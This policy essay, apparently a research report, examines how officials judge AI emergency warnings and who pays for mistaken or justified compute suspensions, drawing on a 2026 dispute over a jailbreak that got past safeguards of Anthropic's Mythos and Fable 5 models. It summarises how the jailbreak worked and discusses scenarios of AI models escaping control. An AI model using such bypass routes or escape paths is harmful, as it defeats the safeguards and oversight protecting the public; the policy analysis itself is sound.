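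The government had good reasons to worry about the underlying model. The UK's AI Security Institute rated Mythos substantially more capable at cyberattacks than any model it had tested, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026). Only safeguards kept the public from using those abilities, and Amazon had found a way past some of them. If officials had waited for a full investigation, the model would have remained available to hackers.

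Anthropic agreed that the technique worked but thought it did little harm. The company said the technique involved asking Fable 5 to read a particular set of code and fix any flaws, which is routine defensive work. When Anthropic repeated the tests on weaker models, several found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also obtained code showing how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could produce such code too.

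Anthropic had a large financial interest in this conclusion. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that hostility with the administration could have obstructed the sale. Anthropic's first statement mentioned only the discovery of minor vulnerabilities, and the company did not mention the exploit code until June 30. That omission is a reason for caution, although the later comparison is easier to check than most corporate reassurances because anyone with the Amazon report could repeat it on the other models.

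Some outside experts supported Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions an ordinary defender would ask. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter against the restrictions, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Their general experience with AI models was relevant, but they may not have examined this jailbreak. Many also used such models in their work and had their own reasons to want access.

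Officials also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), but the basis for that suspicion remains unexplained. Anthropic said the White House had not raised it during their discussions of the jailbreak and the controls. The officials' case was stronger than the one they made in public if they had good evidence for the suspicion, but much weaker if they had only the dispute over the Korean firm.

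### Why the controls ended, and what is still secret

On June 26 the government let a selected group of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new safeguard that, by its own measurements, blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The safeguard also blocked more harmless coding requests. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, Lutnick said in his final letter that Anthropic had promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity.

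Lutnick said the department had evaluated the risks "now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. That wording is consistent with either a danger that Anthropic had fixed or one that was small from the start.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. He testified that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). Kessler pointed to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the body that assesses models. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested its old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. The government has not published any evidence of Chinese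 access or any assessment showing what its testers thought on June 12.

The order may have been a false alarm, but the public evidence is not enough to tell. Both sides agree that Amazon found a real way past a safeguard. Anthropic has the stronger public case on how much the jailbreak added to a hacker's abilities, mainly because the government has not answered Anthropic's comparison with other models. But officials may have had evidence they could not share. Lifting the controls does not prove they were unnecessary, because Anthropic changed its safeguards first.

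The case differs from a mass compute suspension. The danger was that people would misuse a model, and nobody suggested that the model had escaped. One company could withdraw it in an evening without searching for copies, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. Some outsiders suffered, since British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5, according to a member of the UK Parliament whom Nolan cites. In a mass suspension, the authority would have to convince many cloud providers and perhaps foreign governments, which might have done nothing wrong. A letter without evidence would be much less likely to persuade them to act quickly.

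### Who might raise the next alarm

The developer usually knows most about its own model and could lose customers by admitting that the model had escaped, so officials should take such an admission very seriously and treat the developer's reassurances more cautiously. General claims about a model's power, however, can attract investors as well as alarm the public. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* reports that some observers blamed the June order partly on Anthropic's publicity about how dangerous Mythos was. A company that has stressed a model's dangers for months will have trouble persuading officials that a flaw in the model's safeguards is minor.

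A rival may be the first to notice an attack on its own systems, but it could gain customers from another company's shutdown. Officials can ask it for the prompts, logs and files behind its claim, and have someone else repeat the test. They should also ask whether it would support the same restrictions on its own models. Jassy's concern about all advanced models made Amazon's warning look less like an attempt to harm one competitor.

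Employees sometimes recognize a danger before their managers admit it, and some risk their careers to report it. The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets argued against launching in cold weather. NASA challenged their evidence, and the company's managers overruled them. The engineers were right about the danger but had incomplete data. Many employees who warn of an AI threat will also have incomplete data. Someone who finds a suspicious log entry, for example, may not know that a colleague has already explained it, so officials need a way to question the employee in confidence and get the company's records quickly.

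Outside evaluators have less to gain, but they often depend on developers for access, as METR's investigators did at OpenAI. In June, Anthropic chose who would review the Amazon report, which gave officials a reason to discount the result. According to Axios, some officials dismissed an expert Anthropic had enlisted, calling the person a "radical Democrat," although a person's politics are not evidence that a technical finding is wrong. Both sides would find it harder to reject a reviewer they had accepted before the dispute began.

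A foreign government that warns of a dangerous AI might have detected it on servers in its territory that nobody else can inspect, or it might be trying to trick a competitor into closing data centers. Its warning would be more convincing if it had already closed the affected sites at home and would share its traffic records. Participants in RAND's exercises wanted China's help against a rogue AI, so the United States and China would have to believe each other quickly. Independent measurements can reduce the need for trust. In April 1986, instruments at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radioactive material from Chernobyl before the Soviet government admitted there had been an accident.

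### Secret evidence

An intelligence agency might detect an escaped AI through an informant or a tapped network, and could lose that source by explaining how it knew. If it withholds the explanation, listeners cannot tell whether it has excellent evidence or almost none. In Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), a salesperson can prove a product's quality for free, so buyers assume the worst about anything left unproved. Listeners cannot safely assume the same about an agency, because it has an innocent reason to withhold its proof.

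Secrecy can also hide that several reports depend on one person. In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations that Iraq had mobile factories for biological weapons, and cited several sources. The most important was an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had invented the story. German intelligence controlled access to him, so American analysts relied heavily on reports they could not properly check.

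People can exaggerate secret findings as they pass them on. On June 11, 2026, Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that an AI tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and attributed this to the head of the National Security Agency. An unnamed official later told the Associated Press that the tool, Anthropic's Mythos model, had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours in an authorized test, but that this did not mean it could exploit them so quickly (KIRO 7, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). SAN's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* reports that a journalist who had spread the senator's quotation regretted leaving out caveats. The official's version was still worrying, but it would make a much weaker case for an emergency order.

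After the June dispute, the administration also kept its framework for reviewing new models secret, and in August it told a few technology firms that it would not publish it. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry concern that other firms might not volunteer for reviews they knew too little about. One critic quoted in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) accepted that officials might need to classify the tests but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works." The distinction is sensible because developers could prepare for a test they had seen, but knowing who decides and how to appeal would not help a model pass.

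Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the group's lawsuit to obtain the framework. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release it. CAISI's work may become less visible too. In June Republican Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. He supported the government's security work but asked it to keep publishing research where possible (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). Without published evaluations, outsiders cannot build a record of CAISI's accuracy before an emergency.

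### The 2009 influenza declaration

Secrecy about its advisers hurt the World Health Organization (WHO). On June 11, 2009, its director-general, Margaret Chan, declared an influenza pandemic after consulting an emergency committee. By then, 74 countries had reported nearly 30,000 confirmed cases of a new virus. The declaration was defensible because the WHO's criteria depended on how the virus was spreading, not on how many people it killed. But it also activated contracts that some governments had signed with vaccine makers.

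The WHO kept most committee members' names secret, saying that this protected them from outside pressure. In June 2010, Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter reported in the medical journal *BMJ* that some of the people who wrote the WHO's 2004 guidance on pandemic influenza had received money from companies that made influenza drugs. The WHO had not published those links. The virus had proved milder than many people feared, and critics could suggest that drug companies had created the scare, although the payments did not show that anyone had bought the 2009 decision. Because most committee members' names were secret, outsiders could not check whether those members had similar ties.

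An independent review committee reported in 2011. Its chair, Harvey Fineberg, had co-written the study of the 1976 swine flu program. The committee found no evidence of wrongdoing and noted that no critic had produced direct evidence of commercial influence. But it criticized the WHO for keeping the advisers' names secret and for lacking adequate procedures to disclose and manage conflicts of interest. It also thought the WHO had invited suspicion by changing, without explanation, an online description of pandemics that had mentioned enormous numbers of deaths.

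The dispute's effect on people's behavior is hard to measure because most vaccination campaigns had ended before the *BMJ* article appeared. The damage to the WHO's reputation is clearer. The WHO spent much of 2010 defending its motives, and it named the committee's members only in August, when it declared the pandemic over.

An authority responding to an AI alarm would have difficulty finding experts without ties to industry. Many people who understand advanced models work for AI companies, own shares in them or receive research funding from them. Excluding all of these experts could leave officials with advisers who know too little. The authority could instead publish the experts' interests before any alarm, and bar them from voting on matters involving their own company or its direct competitors.

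### Ways to make warnings more credible

Sharing evidence has the strongest support, since it follows from the economic models and is consistent with Mileti and Sorensen's finding that people try to confirm a warning before they act. In October 1962, Adlai Stevenson, the US ambassador to the United Nations, showed the Security Council aerial photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Other governments could inspect the pictures without taking Washington's word for everything. An authority asking for a mass suspension could similarly give cloud providers the network addresses and program files that led to the alarm, so that each could search its own machines.

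Governments sometimes publish their conclusions but keep most of the proof secret, which makes their warnings less persuasive. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States repeatedly warned that an attack was coming. French and German officials remained doubtful, and the errors over Iraq had left many people wary of American intelligence. An intelligence agency can partly avoid this problem by letting a few trusted outsiders inspect the secret evidence, though everyone else then has to rely on those outsiders' judgment.

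Shared scales can help people compare claims. After the June dispute, Anthropic began drafting one for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how far a jailbreak goes beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Under the first criterion, both sides of the dispute would have had to compare Fable 5 with other models. The proposal was still a draft on June 30, and the companies writing it have an interest in how severe the flaws in their own products appear. Assessing an escaped AI would require a different scale, covering such things as how many independent copies exist.

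The evidence for standing technical panels is mixed. A council of US earthquake scientists publicly rejected the prediction about Peru in January 1981, months before the expected date, but many people in Lima were still afraid. In 1990 a business consultant, Iben Browning, predicted a major earthquake in the central United States around December 3. A scientific panel dismissed the prediction in October, after months of news coverage, but many schools still closed on the day. The panels gave officials better advice but did not remove public fear. A panel for AI alarms would have to review evidence within hours, so its members would need to be on call and already have security clearances.

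Published reviews come too late to guide decisions during an alarm, but they can correct procedures and give sources a record that others can judge. The WHO has since published the names of emergency committee members, including those who advised it on Ebola in 2014. There is less evidence that reviews restore trust, and people who suspect a cover-up may distrust the reviewers too. An authority could reduce that risk by naming the reviewers in advance and promising, when it orders a suspension, to publish its evidence by a fixed date. Officials would then have more to lose by exaggerating what they knew.

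## Who pays: compensation and liability

If a cloud company suspended computing because it believed a warning, ordinary contracts and insurance would leave much of the loss with people who had no say in the decision, and US law would seldom require the government to reimburse them. This affects safety as well as fairness, because a company that expects to bear its own losses has a reason not to report a strange program on its servers.

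### How the loss moves down the chain

Suppose a dental clinic uses a small firm's booking software, which runs on servers rented from AWS, and a suspension shuts down that AWS region for a week. The clinic loses $50,000 in appointments. It has no contract with AWS, so it can only ask the software firm for compensation, and the software firm can only ask AWS.

The firm would not get much. AWS's *Amazon Compute Service Level Agreement*, which covers rented virtual machines, limits customers to the remedies it lists when the service is unavailable, which in practice means a service credit, a discount on the bill. Bloomberg Law's *After a Cloud Outage, Contracts (and Facts) Matter* (2021) describes this arrangement as the industry standard. For one service that passes requests between programs, AWS credits 25% of the bill if the service works for 95% to 99% of the month and 100% if it works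 for less than 95%. On that scale, a firm that pays $10,000 a month would get $2,500 for a one-day closure and $10,000 for a week.

The firm probably wouldn't receive even those credits in a suspension. The agreement excludes failures caused by anything outside AWS's reasonable control, which would presumably include a government order. AWS can also suspend a customer whose use of its services poses a security risk, and according to ConductAtlas' *No SLA credits during suspension period*, it owes no credits for that time. The firm could sue instead, but the main customer agreement excludes lost profits and caps AWS's liability at what the firm paid for the relevant services over the previous 12 months, according to ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability and Damages Cap*.

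The software firm may have protected itself in the same way. Under a reseller's terms reproduced in Law Insider's *Common use of Amazon Web Services Clause in Contracts*, customers get no credits during a suspension and still pay for data storage. GeoReport, a small software company, excludes liability in its *Force Majeure* terms for delays caused by government actions, cyberattacks or internet failures, and either side can end the affected service only after 30 days. The clinic would therefore bear its own $50,000 loss, and its patients would have no claim for a week of toothache.

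These contracts also give a provider a reason to wait for an order. If it closed a region on its own initiative, innocent customers could claim credits, arguing that the closure was within its control and that their use had posed no risk. If it waited until an official ordered the closure, it would owe them nothing. A law could remove this difference by treating a prompt voluntary closure like an ordered one, provided the provider had evidence and reported it.

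Orders can also cause losses that they don't require. The export-control order of June 2026 covered only foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, but Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that companies using the models could lose service even if their American staff posed no access problem. An insurer could argue that the developer's decision caused such a customer's loss of service, and the developer could reply that the government had left it no practical alternative.

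### What insurance usually covers

Business-interruption insurance replaces income that a company loses while it cannot operate. The traditional kind is part of a property policy and usually pays only after physical damage, such as a fire. A suspended server is undamaged, so most of these policies would pay nothing. US courts rejected most claims for pandemic closures on similar grounds.

Cyber insurance is more promising. Many policies cover income lost when a supplier's computers fail, and some cover a shutdown that the policyholder orders to contain an attack. But policies often exclude the first eight to 12 hours of an outage, failures of power or telecommunications networks, and losses from government seizures or orders. A 12-hour waiting period would remove half the claim for a one-day suspension. After the CrowdStrike failure in 2024, Parametrix estimated that cyber policies would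 cover only 10% to 20% of the losses of the large companies it studied.

The best test of how courts read such policies is *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance*, which the UK Supreme Court decided in January 2021. The regulator brought the case on behalf of businesses that closed during the pandemic, using 21 sample policies. Some covered interruption caused by a disease within a set distance of the business, often 25 miles. Insurers argued that the government would have closed the country anyway because of cases elsewhere, so the local cases had not caused the loss.

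The court disagreed. It imagined 20 people pushing a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. No single push was necessary, but it would be absurd to say that nobody caused the fall. In the same way, every case of COVID-19 known when the government acted was an equal cause of the national restrictions, so a business needed only one case within its radius. The court also held that an official instruction could count as a restriction before it had legal force, if people would reasonably understand that they had to comply.

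Both points would matter after a mass suspension. If an AI had spread to ten cloud regions, an insurer that covered malicious software in one of them could not easily refuse to pay by arguing that the other nine would have led to the same order. A firm phone call from a minister might also count as a restriction. But policyholders won because their policies had unusually broad wording. Most small businesses had bought cover only for property damage, and insurers have since added exclusions for infectious disease.

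The ruling would not help much after a false alarm. The disease clauses required an actual case of the disease, and a policy that similarly required actual malicious software would pay nothing if investigators found none. A clause that required only an official order would still pay. Two shops that closed under the same order could therefore receive very different amounts because their policies were worded differently.

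### When the US government owes compensation

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. A severe restriction on property can also count as a taking. Courts have been reluctant to find a taking when officials were trying to prevent a greater harm.

*Miller v. Schoene* (1928) arose after Virginia ordered landowners to cut down red cedars near apple orchards because the cedars carried a fungus that damaged apple trees. The owners could keep the wood but got nothing for the lost value of the living trees. The Supreme Court ruled that the state could choose to save the more valuable property. It reasoned that doing nothing would also have been a choice, since the fungus would then have damaged the orchards.

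As Japanese troops approached Manila in December 1941, the US Army destroyed oil companies' terminals so that the enemy could not use them. The government paid for the fuel and equipment it had used or destroyed, but refused to pay for the terminals. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court sided with the government and compared the demolition to pulling down a house to stop a fire. Two justices dissented because they thought the public should pay when the government sacrifices one owner's property for everyone's benefit.

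A suspension would leave data centers intact, so their owners would have a weaker claim than the oil companies. They would also have to overcome *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), which concerned a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe. The Supreme Court held that a temporary ban is not automatically a taking, even if the owner cannot build anything while it lasts. Courts must instead weigh the economic impact, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. A suspension of a few days would rarely count as a taking under that test.

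Most pandemic-era decisions followed this approach. Pennsylvania's highest court ruled in *Friends of Danny DeVito v. Wolf* (2020) that the governor's closure of businesses was temporary and not a taking. A federal appeals court reached the same result in 2022 for a Mississippi tanning salon that had closed for about seven weeks. But in *Darby Development v. United States* (2024), another appeals court let landlords pursue a claim over the federal eviction ban, which had forced them to let tenants stay on their property. That resembles a physical occupation more than a business closure does.

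In an AI emergency, a company's claim to compensation could depend on whether officials shut down its servers or used them. If officials only ordered the company to switch off its servers, it would probably have to bear the loss. If they took over the servers to run their own search programs, they would be using the company's property, and it would have a better claim to payment.

Whether the government must pay is harder to decide after a false alarm. In *TrinCo Investment v. United States* (2013), the Forest Service had burned private timber while fighting a wildfire. An appeals court refused to dismiss the owner's claim because necessity excuses the government from paying only in an actual emergency with imminent danger. A cloud provider could argue that a suspension based on forged evidence was never necessary. The government would reply that judges should consider what officials reasonably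 believed at the time. No court has settled that question for computing.

Most customers would have no claim. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had a contract to buy steel below the market price, but the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output. The Supreme Court held that the government had taken the steel and not the buyer's contract, so it owed the buyer nothing. The clinic is in a similar position because it owns no servers and has lost only a service.

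Congress could still promise compensation. The U.S. House of Representatives' AI Kill Switch Act offers none, although it would require developers to tell users how an order might affect them. A developer that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. That fine might not persuade a large cloud provider to comply if a later law used it to enforce orders to close cloud regions. AWS had revenue of about $108 billion in 2024, or almost $300 million a day, so it could lose far more by obeying than by paying the fine.

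### Germany's special sacrifice and a British proposal

German law uses a different test, based on whether the state has made one person bear a special sacrifice that others did not share. On March 17, 2022, the Federal Court of Justice applied this test to a hotel and restaurant owner in Brandenburg who had closed to the public for about two weeks in spring 2020. Germany's infection law compensates people whom officials individually bar from work because they may be infectious. The owner sought the same compensation for a business with no known infections.

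The court refused to award compensation. The closures had affected so many businesses that this owner had made no special sacrifice, and only the legislature, not judges, could create a compensation program for the whole economy. The owner had also already received €60,000 in emergency aid.

Under the German rule, the broadest mistaken suspension would create the fewest legal rights to compensation. If officials closed only one data center, its operator might have a claim, but if they closed every data center in the country, each operator's sacrifice would be ordinary and the claim would fail. Legislatures should therefore pass an aid law before an emergency, because victims of a broad closure would depend on it.

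In Britain, an amendment by Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, would let ministers shut down data centers in an AI emergency. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* allows the High Court to order compensation, but ties this remedy to the enforcement powers ministers could use when they suspected an operator of breaking the rules. It gives no express right to compensation to operators that obeyed a shutdown order, or to customers. The amendment would work better if it put these groups ahead of operators suspected of breaking the rules. The Commons had not considered it as of June 3, 2026.

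### When one country's suspension harms another

A suspension in one country could cut off hospitals in another country that rents its servers. The first country might then have broken a treaty, such as one that protects foreign investors. Its best defense would be necessity, which the United Nations' International Law Commission set out in Article 25 of its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The first country would have to show that breaking the treaty was the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, and that doing so did not seriously damage another country's essential interests. It could not use the defense if it had contributed to the danger.

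These conditions would be hard to meet. If throttling could have contained the AI, shutting down whole regions was not the only way to do it. A government that had ignored warnings about its own developers might have contributed to the emergency. And cutting off a neighbor's hospitals could damage that neighbor's essential interests as much as the AI would have.

Under the Commission's commentary on Article 25, some uncertainty about the future does not rule out the defense if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the danger. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's claim that environmental dangers had justified abandoning a dam project, because Hungary had not shown that they were imminent. A single alarm with a 0.94% chance of being genuine, as in the earlier example, would almost certainly be insufficient evidence,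 so a government could follow the cost-loss rule correctly and still have no legal defense.

A country may still have to pay compensation even if its defense succeeds. Article 27 requires it to resume its obligations once the emergency ends, and leaves open whether it must compensate for material loss. Tribunals have disagreed about what that means. During the economic crisis of 2001 and 2002, Argentina stopped letting foreign-owned gas companies charge prices linked to the dollar. Several investors brought claims under the same treaty between Argentina and the United States.

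| Case | Was Argentina's plea of necessity successful? | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| *CMS* (2005) | No, partly because Argentina had contributed to the crisis | $133.2 million |
| *LG&E* (2006–2007) | Yes, for about 17 months | $57.4 million, for losses outside that period |
| *Continental Casualty* (2008) | Yes, for most measures | $2.8 million |

The claims against Argentina differed in size and subject, so the amounts are not directly comparable. But the *CMS* and *LG&E* tribunals reached opposite conclusions about whether necessity excused Argentina in the same crisis. A government that closed cloud regions today could not know whether it would owe its neighbors nothing or billions. Governments that share cloud regions could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance on who pays and which foreign hospitals stay online.

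### What livestock payments show about incentives

Governments have long paid farmers for animals killed to stop a disease. Farmers, like cloud providers, often notice a problem before officials do and can hide it for a while.

Without compensation, a provider may lose less money by hiding suspicious activity than by reporting it. In an example with invented numbers, a provider that reports the activity loses $100 million because officials close its data centers. If it stays silent, there is a 30% chance that officials will find out, close the data centers anyway and fine it $50 million. Silence has an expected cost of 30% × $150 million, or $45 million, so the provider reports only if the government covers more than 55% of its loss from the closure.

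Suppose that better security would cost $2 million a year and cut the annual chance of such an incident from 10% to 4%. With 60% compensation, a reported incident costs the provider $40 million, so better security saves it an average of $2.4 million a year and is worth buying. With 80% compensation, it saves only $1.2 million, so the provider doesn't buy it. In this example, only compensation between 55% and about 67% leads to both honest reporting and good security.

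A regulator could not set a rate that precisely. It could instead pay 80% only to providers that had already adopted the security measures. A secure provider would then expect to pay $2.8 million a year, including the measures, while a careless one would expect to pay $4.5 million even if it hid its incidents. This would remove most of providers' fear of reporting while keeping carelessness more expensive than security.

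Evidence from farming supports both halves of this argument. Fred Kuchler and Shannon Hamm (2000) studied decades of American payments for sheep with scrapie, a fatal brain disease, and found that farmers reported more cases when payments rose relative to market prices. This suggests that payment encourages reporting, although paying more than an animal is worth could also encourage farmers to have sick animals. In 2006, the World Bank and other organizations recommended paying 75% to 90% of the market value of birds culled because of bird flu, and never more than 100%.

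Payment rules can also reward prompt reporting. Britain compensates poultry farmers for healthy birds that officials kill but not for birds that are already sick, so a farmer who delays reporting while the disease spreads loses money. A computing program could pay providers for clean servers they shut down and reduce the payment for each day they knew about an infected server but didn't report it. The program would need reliable logs to establish when a provider knew of the infection.

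Compensation doesn't guarantee honest reporting. The 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic in Britain probably began on a pig farm whose owner failed to report sick animals for weeks, although the government would have paid for them. A court later convicted him. By the time officials found the disease, sheep sales had spread it to many parts of the country. Payment would do even less to persuade an employee or developer to report a possible AI threat if they feared prosecution or a damaged reputation.

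In the same epidemic, the government paid farmers more than £1.1 billion for slaughtered animals. To speed up the slaughter, it set generous standard rates, which valuers tended to treat as a minimum. Officials also closed footpaths and discouraged visits to the countryside, and tourism and its suppliers lost around £5 billion in revenue. Hotels and guesthouses received some loans and tax relief but no general compensation for lost bookings.

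The government had practical reasons to compensate farmers and not hotels. Farmers could show their losses by counting dead cows, while hotels couldn't prove which guests would have come. The government also needed cooperation from farmers but not from hotels. In a suspension, cloud providers would be in the farmers' position and the clinic in the hotels'. A program designed only to get providers to cooperate could spend billions without compensating the people who lost most.

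### Developers whose systems cause harm

A developer whose system escapes is an obvious party to pay compensation, but the law may not let everyone who loses money in a suspension collect from it. California's lawsuit of November 16, 2026, over the break-in at Hugging Face, is an early test of developer liability. Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to declare OpenAI a public nuisance, order it to change its practices and make it give up profits from risky practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that it had strengthened its safeguards and that the state had singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

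Even if the state wins everything Boone describes, a judge will have ordered OpenAI to change and to give up profits, not to compensate each business that lost money. Businesses that sued for themselves in California would face an unfavorable precedent. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles began in 2015, thousands of households moved out temporarily and local shops lost customers. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that shops with purely financial losses could not sue the gas company for negligence, because there was no clear limit to who else might claim. A bakery that closed during a suspension would probably be unable to sue for negligence for the same reason.

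New laws could change this. The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. Its sponsors also promise civil penalties and leave states free to adopt stronger protections (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, would hold the most advanced developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, meaning victims would not have to prove negligence. It would also void contracts that shift the developer's liability to others, so the developer could not rely on the terms that leave the clinic with its loss.

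None of these descriptions settles whether a precautionary suspension counts as the model's act. If an agent deletes a hospital's records, the model has caused the harm. If officials take the hospital offline to search for the agent, the developer can argue that the government caused it. The argument is stronger if officials closed ten regions when one would have been enough. A clear law would make the developer pay for reasonable emergency measures and the government pay for the rest.

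Strict liability could also discourage developers from reporting that a model has escaped, which is the warning officials most need. The law could reduce damages for a developer that reported an escape within hours and increase them for one that hid it. That would not help if the reduced damages still exceeded everything the company owned, because a company that expects to go bankrupt either way has little reason to report the escape.

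Current penalties are too small to have that effect. California's 2025 AI safety law avoids assigning liability for harm and limits penalties to $1 million (Schwarcz and Wolff, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, 2025). To a company that spends billions on computing, bad publicity and the cost of a lawsuit would matter more than the penalty.

### Officials and experts who misjudge the risk

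US federal officials rarely pay for honest mistakes. If someone sues an official over an act done as part of the job, the government usually replaces the official as defendant. It can then avoid most claims over policy judgments, because the law that allows such lawsuits exempts discretionary decisions. A decision to order or refuse a suspension is almost certainly discretionary.

Under takings law, the government faces more legal risk from suspending computing needlessly than from failing to suspend it when the threat is real. Owners can at least argue that a needless suspension took their property. But in *St. Bernard Parish v. United States* (2018), a case about flooding after Hurricane Katrina, an appeals court held that a failure to act cannot be a taking. The difference may be small in practice, since most claims over a suspension would fail too, but it gives officials another reason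 to wait.

Making officials personally liable would be a poor remedy. No official could pay for a $50 billion mistake on a public salary, and the threat of liability would push them toward whichever error was harder to prove. A better rule would protect officials who decide honestly and punish those who forge evidence, ignore conflicts of interest or use a suspension against political enemies.

Experts face a similar problem. In early 2009, small earthquakes shook the Italian city of L'Aquila for months, and a technician with no official role frightened people by predicting a large one. On March 31, a government commission met there to assess the risk. Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the civil protection department, told a television interviewer that the tremors were favorable because they released energy, which seismologists do not accept. He also agreed that people could relax with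 a glass of wine. On April 6, an earthquake killed 309 people. Some residents who would normally have slept outdoors after a tremor reportedly stayed inside because they had been reassured.

In October 2012, a judge convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The judge faulted them for assessing the risk superficially and reassuring the public, though people around the world described the verdict as punishing scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. In 2014, an appeals court acquitted the six scientists, finding that they were not responsible for the false reassurance, and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in 2015.

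The final result was fairly sensible, because it separated an honest scientific judgment from a misleading public statement. But the scientists had spent three years as defendants or convicts before the appeals court acquitted them, and the commission's new chair and other members resigned in protest after the first verdict. An AI expert who remembered L'Aquila might refuse to advise the government or always warn of danger. If prosecutors pursue only false reassurance, experts can protect themselves by recommending a suspension whenever they have any doubt, and officials will get many more false alarms.

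A government could protect advisers by promising to cover their legal costs and damages unless they lied or hid a conflict of interest. It should also ask them to write down a probability and their reasons. "I think there is a 5% chance that this is real" is harder to turn into false reassurance than "there is nothing to worry about," and a reviewer can later compare it with the evidence the adviser had.

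### Four ways to pay for the same loss

Suppose a week-long closure of several cloud regions causes $20 billion in losses. Cloud providers lose $2 billion, the businesses that rent from them lose $12 billion, and people and companies with no cloud contract lose $6 billion. This closure is smaller than the general suspension in the earlier cost estimate. The table compares four ways of paying for the losses, each with invented terms.

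| Who pays | Terms | Paid if the threat was real and investigators identify the developer | Paid after a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state | 80% of the losses of providers and their customers | $11.2 billion | $11.2 billion |
| An industry fund | $3 billion in savings, plus $5 billion collected from members afterward | $8 billion | $8 billion |
| The responsible developer | Everything it can pay before it goes bankrupt | $5 billion | Nothing |
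| Insurers | 15% of the losses of providers and their customers | $2.1 billion | $2.1 billion or less |

State payment is the most reliable option because it doesn't depend on finding a culprit. Its main drawback is that taxpayers would insure an industry whose carelessness might have caused the emergency. A finance ministry might also resist a justified suspension to protect its own budget. That would be a mistake under the cost-loss rule, because compensation moves the loss from a clinic to taxpayers without making it much larger, so officials should count the $20 billion only once.

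American nuclear power provides a working model for an industry fund. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of each large reactor must carry insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, all the operators contribute. Together they could provide roughly $16 billion. Sharing the bill gives companies a reason to watch one another's safety. But in an AI fund, careful developers would subsidize careless ones unless contributions depended on each company's security record, and a fund with only a few members could fail if the emergency bankrupted several at once.

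Making the developer pay gives it the strongest reason to prevent an escape. But liability is useless after a false alarm, when no one is to blame, and nearly useless if an agent's origin stays unknown. It is also slow, because a developer facing bankruptcy would fight for years over which losses it had caused.

Insurers can pay sooner and charge careless companies more, but a suspension would produce claims from thousands of customers at once, a kind of loss insurers try to avoid. They refused to cover makers of the 1976 swine flu vaccine until Congress made the government liable for most claims over the vaccine's side effects. The government later paid about $90 million. Insurers would probably want a similar guarantee before covering an AI with no record of past losses.

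A combination would work better than any of the four alone. The state could pay the $11.2 billion quickly and recover it later. After a false alarm, the industry fund would repay $8 billion and taxpayers would bear $3.2 billion, which gives the government some reason to avoid needless suspensions. If investigators traced a real threat to a developer, the developer would pay $5 billion, the fund would pay the other $6.2 billion, and taxpayers would get all their money back. Private insurance could cover part of what remained.

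That plan would leave out the $6 billion lost by people with no cloud contract, such as a dental hygienist who went unpaid for a week. They could not easily prove their losses, and processing millions of small claims might cost more than it was worth. Flat emergency grants, like the aid the Brandenburg hotel received, would reach them faster. Covering half of their losses would add $3 billion, and lawmakers could decide before an emergency whether taxpayers or the industry should pay.

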